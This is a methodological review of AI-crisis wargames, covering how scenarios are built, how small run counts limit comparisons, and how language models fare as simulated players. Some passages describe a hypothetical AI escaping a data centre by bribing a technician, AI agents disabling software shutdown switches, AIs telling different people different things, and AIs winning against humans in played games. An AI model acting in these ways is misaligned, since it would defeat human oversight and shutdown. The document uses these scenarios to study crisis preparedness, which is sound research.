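Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. Playing the AI gets harder as the game goes on. A well-informed person can plausibly play it in the first round, but by the last round the AI is supposed to outthink everyone in the room, including the person playing it.

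Suppose the AI player wants to copy the AI out of a guarded data centre and proposes bribing a technician. Another player replies that two people have to approve every transfer, and the facilitator rules that the attempt fails. The group has learned only that two-person approval stopped a plan one person thought of in a few minutes. It might now be too confident in the rule, because a superhuman AI might have found a way out that neither the player nor the facilitator could imagine.

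Designers can ask the AI player for an aim instead of a plan. For example, the player says that the AI tries to escape, and the facilitator sets the odds of success according to the AI's capability level. Similarly, a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win a chess game without being able to predict the moves. But that prediction is based on a long record of grandmasters beating beginners, and no such record exists for superhuman AIs trying to escape from governments. Odds of 90% would therefore be the facilitator's opinion, and players who lose may reasonably want to dispute them.

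Another option is to give the AI player advantages, such as a team of helpers, extra time between rounds or a look at the other teams' secret actions. These represent an AI's many copies, its speed and its access to information fairly well. But they can't supply ideas that no human would have, and a team of five may only produce a larger number of ordinary ideas.

Intelligence Rising mostly avoids the need for someone to play a superhuman AI. Once a team deploys transformative AI, dice determine whether it was safe and the facilitator narrates the ending. Robot Insurgency also has no AI player, since the expert tells the players what the agents have done. The disadvantage of both formats is that players can't negotiate with the AI or discover that it has been telling different things to different people.

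When a person plays the AI, the result is more informative if the AI wins, because players who lose to an ordinary person's plans would presumably also lose to a more intelligent opponent. If the players win, the person may simply have imitated a superintelligence poorly. An AI win still doesn't show that a government would lose, since a government has thousands of specialists and the players are a dozen people with half an hour per round. The facilitator may also have been generous to the AI.

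### Tsunami and the adoption of AGI

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how AGI affects relations between states. Tsunami covers deployment as well as development, which matters because a country can have the best AI in the world and still use it poorly. It focuses on how national leaders make decisions while they bring AGI into their societies and deal with economic, military and cultural challenges. RAND drew lessons from the game about how nations might behave and how to design games on policy issues such as AGI.

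If a game models adoption, the benefit a country gets from AI depends on how widely it uses the technology as well as how advanced it is. For example, one country might have level 4 AI but use it in only 10% of its economy, while its rival uses level 3 AI in 40%. If each country's benefit is its AI level multiplied by the share of its economy using it, the first country scores 0.4 and its rival scores 1.2. If the game instead awards the full benefit as soon as a country builds the AI, the first country leads by 4 to 3. It would make sense for players to race for the next level under the second rule, but under the first, the country at level 4 might do better by training its civil servants to use its AI.

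Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, would presumably find the first rule more realistic. The designer would still need to decide what the downside of faster adoption is. If public support for the government falls by a point for every extra 10% of the economy that adopts AGI, a leader may have to choose between falling behind other countries and losing office. Without a downside, leaders could adopt AGI everywhere on the first turn, and players would learn nothing about why real governments hesitate.

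### Cause and effect against comparability

Unlike players in Robot Insurgency, players in a changing game find out what their decisions lead to, at least within the fiction. The American team in Paris learned within the hour that blocking chips might endanger Taiwan. Other teams also respond to those decisions. A government that announces a pause may find that a company has continued in secret, and an exercise without that company would probably have made the pause look easier.

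Some evidence suggests that role-playing with others helps people predict decisions in conflicts. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices forecast these decisions badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. When people took on the roles and interacted, the groups' decisions matched the real ones much more often. This supports having participants play the rivals and interact, but the research covered conflicts between people, so it doesn't support a game's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research or what a superhuman AI would do.

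The consequences that players see are also only as accurate as the facilitator's beliefs. If a facilitator thinks that export controls provoke China, the players will see them provoke China. They may remember this more vividly than a sentence in a briefing, even though both come from the same kind of source. Facilitators could tell players afterwards which results came from rules, dice or judgement. In Avin and colleagues' early games, players could record when they disagreed with how the facilitator had resolved their actions, which at least identifies the doubtful judgements.

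The main drawback of letting the AI improve during play is that games become hard to compare. If five yes-or-no events matter in a game, they can combine in 32 ways, so 43 games would average only 1.3 per combination. Intelligence Rising has far more than five such events. Its facilitators can say that races were common, but they can't isolate the effect of an early treaty by comparing two games that were identical until somebody signed one. Cautious players may have been more likely both to sign treaties and to invest in safety, so the treaties weren't necessarily responsible for better endings in games with treaties.

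Girven says that RAND's fixed scenarios, which are easier to compare, are beginning to show how the quality of decisions changes as technology accelerates. A game with an explicit progress rule seems better suited to that question, since the designer could give half the groups a speed-up of 2 and the other half 2.5, then compare their treaties. For a fair comparison, the groups would otherwise have to face the same events.

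Designers can make games in which the AI improves easier to compare while still letting players' decisions affect what happens. They could roll the dice for technical progress and elections in advance and use the same results for every group. They could also interrupt every game when the AI reaches level 3 and ask the players the same questions, such as whether to pause and whom they trust. For major decisions, two adjudicators could write down their odds separately before discussing them. If one gives a stolen model a 20% chance of working and the other gives it 80%, the organisers will know that the rest of that game depends heavily on who was running it.

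## How far the scenario decides the response

Suppose most groups facing a weak AI recommend waiting, while most groups facing a strong AI recommend disconnecting data centres. The AI's capability might explain the difference, but so might other features of the strong-AI exercise: more people died in the scenario, the players came from the armed forces, the facilitator asked about shutdowns early on, or the notetaker wrote down every mention of them. RAND's published scenarios differ in several of these ways at once.

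To find out how far a scenario decides the response, researchers have to change one part of it and keep the rest the same. A few have done this in exercises involving AI. Players reacted more to what a rival country seemed to want, and perhaps to not knowing what its AI could do, than to how accurate an AI was. But none of these experiments involved anything like AGI, and none had enough groups to rule out moderate effects.

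### Who was in the room

The four groups that played Robot Insurgency had very different members, as Smith and colleagues show in their count of players.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior officials, current or former | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Government staff, current or former | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
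| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Nine of the 12 players in run 3 were junior analysts, while run 4 had only current or former officials. RAND revised the script between runs, so the officials may also have played a different version from the junior analysts.

Findings shared by all four groups are safer in this respect. Groups of junior analysts and of former deputy secretaries both wanted a way to shut down selected machines, so the request probably doesn't depend on seniority. Findings from only one or two runs are harder to interpret, because Smith and colleagues don't say which runs they came from. Readers can't tell, for example, whether officials or analysts realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone network. RAND could label each finding with its run number without identifying anybody.

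RAND's choice of players also affects the results. The team began with officials whose current or last office dealt substantially with AI policy. It then added agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom the first invitees or RAND's own AI experts recommended. It chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI and its implications for national security.

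Recruiting volunteers through recommendations is a sensible way to find people with something to say about AI, but someone who thinks the subject is overblown is unlikely to be recommended or to volunteer. A real Principals Committee includes the secretary of the Treasury whether or not he is interested in AI. He might ask why anyone believes the expert, and a group without such a person may accept the briefing too easily.

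### From notes to findings

RAND's analysts turned the notes from Robot Insurgency into seven key issues, seven response capabilities and five playbooks. Some of these rest on the analysts' own inferences. For example, after two groups discussed the public's reaction, Smith and colleagues concluded that the government needs to track Americans' perception of the threat, likely response and general mood. The published account doesn't show whether any player asked for this.

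The wording of a finding can also make support look broader than it was. In all four runs, "at least some participants" argued that defenders would need their own AI. One person per run would make that true, so anywhere from 4 to 50 players may have held this view. A show of hands at the end of each turn would take a minute and remove most of the doubt.

Researchers who want to compare two versions of a scenario need a stricter procedure. Two analysts could read the notes separately, without knowing which version each group played, and mark every passage that asks for a particular response capability. The researchers would then check how far the analysts agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose that each marks 70 of 100 passages as requests for a shutdown tool and that they agree about 80 passages. Two people marking 70% of passages at random would agree about 58% of the time (0.7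 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is therefore

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The two analysts agreed 80% of the time about what players asked for, which closes only about half the gap between chance and perfect agreement. A modest difference between versions could therefore easily come from how the analysts read the notes.

Even a perfect record of the measures players wanted would not show that those measures would work. Some players in Robot Insurgency pointed out, for example, that agents controlling a robot might disable a shutdown switch in its software, so manufacturers might have to build in a physical switch.

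Players also never had to choose among their requests, so a group that could ask for shutdown switches, backup systems and a back channel to China had no reason to leave one out. A designer could give each player 100 points to divide among the requests. This wouldn't show which ones work either, but it would show which ones players would give up first.

### Control and treatment games

Political scientists have a method for separating the causes. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) explains how to use wargames to develop and test theories, including how to handle recruitment and bias. Lin-Greenberg describes the central idea in an article for the defence site War on the Rocks. Researchers run "control" and "treatment" games in parallel with different groups of players, using scenarios that differ in only one feature. If they assign players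 at random, differences in age, experience or temperament tend to even out as the number of groups grows, and a consistent difference in the groups' choices probably comes from that feature.

For an AGI exercise, the feature could be a single sentence in the expert's briefing. Half the groups would hear that the agents lose track of their task within a day, and the other half that they can work for months. Each facilitator would run both versions, in random order, so that one person's leading questions didn't affect only one version. The researchers would also decide beforehand which recommendations to count. Otherwise they could search through dozens of differences and report one that stood out by chance.

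The method has drawbacks. In *Article Review 157*, Tecott (2022) reviews the work of Lin-Greenberg and colleagues and describes a trade-off between immersing players in a story and isolating the effect of one factor. Tecott also doubts that players would think as policymakers do when cities and millions of lives are at stake. A result from one scenario may also not carry over to another. For example, longer-lasting agents might make players more willing to cut off data centres in a cyber crisis but not in a pandemic.

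No published experiment of this kind seems to give human players AGI at different capability levels. Two experiments come closest, one with an AI weapon and one with a rival state's military AI.

### An AI weapon at two levels of accuracy

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds into 48 teams for *Human vs. Machine*. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026. Small Chinese militia boats surround an American carrier group near Taiwan and manoeuvre dangerously close to its ships. The group's commander wants permission to switch on an AI defence system that can pick targets and, if allowed, fire without a person's approval.

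The researchers randomly varied the AI's reported accuracy and the crew's training. Some teams read that the AI had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in tests, while others read 95–99%. The crew had either basic training or extensive practice under stress. Each team then chose rules of engagement, from holding fire in all circumstances to letting the AI fire by itself.

In the second turn, every team, whatever it had advised, learned that the president had used the system and that the system had killed Chinese fishermen by mistake. The researchers then varied China's reaction. In one version, China claimed the seas around Taiwan as its internal waters and moved to control the island's airspace. In the other, it condemned the United States but called for calm, and its boats withdrew from around the carrier group.

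China's reaction affected what the human teams chose. The system's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. This is surprising at first, because a system that is wrong 15 to 30% of the time is much more dangerous than one that is wrong 1 to 5% of the time. Perhaps many teams thought even a rare mistake was too risky in a standoff with China, or paid little attention to a percentage in a long briefing.

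The experiment may also have had too few teams to detect an effect. If the researchers split the 48 teams evenly, they had 24 for each level of accuracy. A study of that size can reliably detect a rise from 30% to about 68% in the share of teams choosing an action, but will often miss a smaller one. A change from 30% to 45% would matter to a navy, but this experiment would probably have missed it.

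The two treatments also differed in size. A team with the less accurate system saw one changed figure, while a team facing the more aggressive China learned of a secret speech by Xi Jinping, a claim to the surrounding seas and an attempt to control Taiwan's flights. This makes it hard to conclude that players care more about a rival's intentions than about AI in general. They might have reacted strongly to a larger change in the AI, such as letting it command the whole fleet as well.

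Of the six settings for a fictional AI, Lamparth and colleagues mainly changed reliability. The weapon was equally narrow and fast in both versions, and the players decided how independent it was. The result gives designers reason to doubt that a small change in one setting will alter a group's advice, but it provides little evidence about a change as large as replacing the weapon with AGI.

The experiment also contains evidence that a team's disposition affects its response. Among human teams that acted aggressively in the first turn, 94% did so again in the second, compared with 65% of those that had first tried to calm things down. These figures depend on a broad definition of aggression, which includes conducting foreign intelligence and deterring an attack, and Lamparth and colleagues call their classification subjective. Still, if four cautious teams happen to play one version of a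 scenario and four bold teams play another, designers may mistake a difference in temperament for an effect of the scenario.

### A rival's AI, known or unknown

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a smaller experiment in early 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, they played Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a fictional nuclear rival that threatened Green's ally. The organisers had written Purple's moves in advance, so both groups of players faced the same escalation over three rounds. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other group did not know this.

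In the first round, players picked three responses from a menu of 24, and the groups did not differ significantly in the kind or force of the responses they chose. They also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war later on. But in the third round, after Purple had launched widespread conventional strikes, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional attack. The players who didn't know argued that a decisive blow might end the fighting, and the lack of intelligence made them want to compensate with force.

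CSIS presents the experiment as evidence that the level of AI capability has no observable effect on strategy, but the organisers varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how capable it was. They recognise this limit and call for further games in which the rival has no AI or more AI than the players' side.

The third-round difference is also fragile. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If the groups did not really differ and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). Players in the same room also heard each other's arguments, so the 29 players provide less evidence than 29 people answering separately would.

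Still, the result fits what players in Robot Insurgency said, which was that they expected uncertainty about further attacks to make them act more aggressively. Both findings suggest that designers should treat players' knowledge of an AI as a separate setting. Two groups facing identical agents could give different advice because only one was briefed on the agents' limits.

### Two games with opposite endings

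Two games run by the AI Futures Project appear to show a much stronger effect. In these games, a person plays the AI as it grows more capable. In the first, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and humanity won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AIs won that game easily.

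A participant in both games attributed the reversal to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and international influence, so other countries had good reason to accept its proposal. China had little to offer an American government and a leading company that weren't worried about losing control. This explanation is plausible and would interest a diplomat planning for a pause.

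But the comparison uses only one game of each kind. If humanity won half of all such games whichever government was competent, two games would still end differently half the time. The games may also have differed in more than which government was worried. The organisers draw the AI's goals at random, and in the second game the AI's goal was power, within some ethical limits. The players may have differed too. One participant thought that China could have pushed harder for an early deal, though it had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived.

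The organisers could test the explanation by fixing the AI's goals, giving both versions the same starting date and running each many times. Until then, the two games are only anecdotal evidence, but they usefully suggest that the choice of which government takes the danger seriously may matter as much as anything the designers decide about the AI.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that 30% of groups would shut down data centres when the AI is weak and 60% would do so when it is strong. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, known as 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

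n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 30% and 60%, the result is

7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.09 = 39.2

so each version needs about 40 runs. The number changes quickly with the size of the effect.

| Share choosing the action with weak AI | Share with strong AI | Runs per version |
| --- | --- | --- |
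| 30% | 50% | About 90 |
| 30% | 60% | About 40 |
| 30% | 70% | About 21 |
| 30% | 80% | About 12 |

RAND has published results from four to ten runs for most of its individual scenarios. With four runs of each version, a standard exact test finds a significant difference only if all four groups given one version choose the action and none of the groups given the other version do. If the true shares of groups choosing the action are 30% and 60%, this happens about 3% of the time. Ten runs of each version raise the chance of a significant result to about 12%, so a null result would still give researchers almost no information about whether capability matters.

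RAND never designed its runs to compare scenarios. Four runs are enough to collect ideas, but too few for comparing two scenarios after the fact. League and Dawson (2026) say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that small numbers of runs with uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming because resources are limited, but would be unacceptable in other sciences. Comparing two versions of a scenario, with 40 runs of each, would take 80 runs, or 1,920 player-hours with 12 players and two hours per run. At RAND's first-year pace, that would take about a year and a half. Comparing three capability levels would take 120 runs.

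Designers can get much more data from each run by collecting players' individual answers. Before any discussion, each player could read the briefing and privately write down whether to shut the data centres. Four runs with 12 players each would give 48 answers for each version. These answers are nearly independent if researchers assign players at random and nobody has talked yet.

Once the discussion begins, people influence each other and the answers become less informative. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *ρ*, between the answers of people in the same group. With *m* people in a group, researchers need more answers by a factor of

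1 + (m − 1)ρ

If *ρ* is 0.2 and *m* is 12, the factor is 3.2. Matching 40 independent answers then takes 128 answers, so each version needs 11 runs instead of four. Counting each group as one answer would require 40 runs.

An even cheaper design gives players in the same session different versions of the AI. Half would privately read about agents that fail within a day, and the other half about agents that last for months. Everyone would write down their advice before the facilitator gave the whole group one version to discuss. Seven sessions of 12 people would supply 42 answers for each version, and every facilitator would cover both. However, private answers only show what individuals think after a briefing. A committee might reach a quite different decision, perhaps because the player acting as secretary of defence is persuasive, and only whole-group runs can measure that.

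### Language models as cheap players

Researchers could also replace the human players with language models. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built a system called Snow Globe in which language models can write the scenario, play every role and adjudicate the results. They used it to simulate a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute on a consumer graphics card. A small human group might need 20 minutes or more. At the simulation's speed, 80 runs would take little more than an hour.

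Simulated players do respond to changes in a scenario, sometimes dramatically. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises, nine without a deadline and 12 with one. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. A human exercise might be just as sensitive to a deadline, which would matter for scenarios such as Two Moonshots, where China gives itself 12 months to reach AGI. But each pair of models played only three games of each kind, and the crises also differed in other ways.

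The structure of the game may matter more than what either side can do. League and Dawson played two nuclear-armed AI players against each other over a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. The researchers ran each version only a few times. If the pattern holds, a designer who changes both the AI's capability and the players' instructions could easily mistake the effect of the instructions for an effect of the capability.

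Other experiments suggest that the set-up strongly influences the outcome. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, made two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier study's wargame and substantially reduced how often models escalated. Hogan and Brennen gave simulated leaders either a "dove" persona, which put peace first, or a "hawk" persona, which put national interests first. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks.

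Lamparth and colleagues, however, found that describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. The two studies may not conflict, because Snow Globe's personas included goals. Its hawks were told to pursue their aim even if it required a war. A model may follow an instruction about what to achieve much more reliably than it imitates a type of person. Lamparth and colleagues also had one model write the dialogue for a whole team, while Snow Globe prompts each player separately.

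Lamparth and colleagues ran the same scenario with people and with models, so they could check how well models stand in for people. China's behaviour affected the responses of the human teams and all three models tested, while the weapon's accuracy did not. But the crew's training also affected GPT-3.5's responses, so a researcher who used only that model would have reported an effect that the human experiment didn't find. This difference may be partly due to sample size, since the researchers ran 80 simulated games per model, compared with 48 human teams.

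The match was weaker for individual actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, GPT-4 matched people on 10, and the newer GPT-4o on 9. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, even when the researchers told them to discuss the options. This is a serious weakness for crisis exercises, whose results come largely from arguments between people with different responsibilities. Making the simulated discussion longer also changed how aggressive the teams were.

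These models are old by now. Newer ones may argue more convincingly, but they might also differ from people in new ways, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with each generation. Running one model a thousand times doesn't solve the problem, because it only gives a very precise estimate of what that model does, including any bias it learned in training. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that this bias comes from the training text, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson think the structure of the games could be responsible instead, but say that their own runs can't settle the question.

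If designers of an AI crisis exercise ask a language model whether to shut down dangerous AI systems, its answer may partly reflect how its developer trained it to talk about AI risk, a complication that a nuclear crisis doesn't have. Two companies' models could then give different answers for reasons unrelated to the scenario.

Language models are therefore poor evidence about what officials would do, but they can help designers prepare. A designer could have simulated players read 50 versions of a briefing and find that one sentence gives away the culprit, or that a question has no consistent answer. Models can also play an opponent. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* describes an exercise in which an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis. The AI put realistic pressure on the attachés but was weak at imitating the psychology of leaders and the friction within institutions.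 A designer could use simulations to narrow many possible changes to the two or three most promising, then test those with people.

### Do the exercises persuade players that AI is dangerous?

A sceptic could still object that the exercises mainly change the players' views. An official spends two hours in a story in which AI has killed 26 people and is taking over factories. An expert presents it, colleagues take it seriously, and nobody has time to ask whether it could happen. The official may leave more worried and then support policies because of a fictional crisis.

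Wargames can change minds. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recalls Proud Prophet, an American wargame of 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Many people would call that a good result. But the game's designers and players had made up the outcome that persuaded people, and a misleading game might have been just as persuasive.

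Tecott points out that a designer who wants to teach makes different choices from one who wants to learn. A designer who wants players to worry more about escalation, for example, may let fighting escalate easily. Adjudicators sometimes push a game in the direction they prefer without acknowledging it. An article on the security law site Lawfare raises the related worry that a sponsor could steer a game towards results that justify a programme it already wants.

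Smith and colleagues describe their exercises as research into how the United States might respond to a crisis. They emphasised loss of control because many people describe the potential damage as very large, though they say it is unclear how the risk would appear. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a subject, but it also means that the danger is an assumption of the exercise, so a player's greater fear afterwards is not independent evidence that the danger is real.

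RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund efforts to reduce risks from AI. It says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. The objection doesn't depend on their influence, since designers who worry about AI may write frightening scenarios without anyone asking them to.

Designers can fairly defend much of what they do. RAND's stated goal is preparedness, and a planner can practise for an earthquake without believing one is likely this year. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also warn players that its timetable is accelerated. As in the 1995 cyber exercises, players may become more worried because they have learned something true.

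Some findings from an exercise depend less on the scenario than others. If players discover that no agency knows which data centres to disconnect first, that gap is real whether or not the exercise frightened them. But players who say afterwards that AI is more likely to escape human control may only be repeating the briefing, so organisers should not use those opinions as evidence of how likely the danger is.

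Researchers could test whether the format itself persuades people by randomly assigning half of a group of officials to play the exercise and the other half to hear a two-hour lecture containing the same facts. Both halves would estimate the chance of a deadly AI incident within five years before the session, straight after it and three months later. If the players' estimates rose much more than the listeners', the extra worry would come from taking part in the story, because both halves had the same information. Giving some of the players a relief turn would help to show how much of the alarm comes from the ending.
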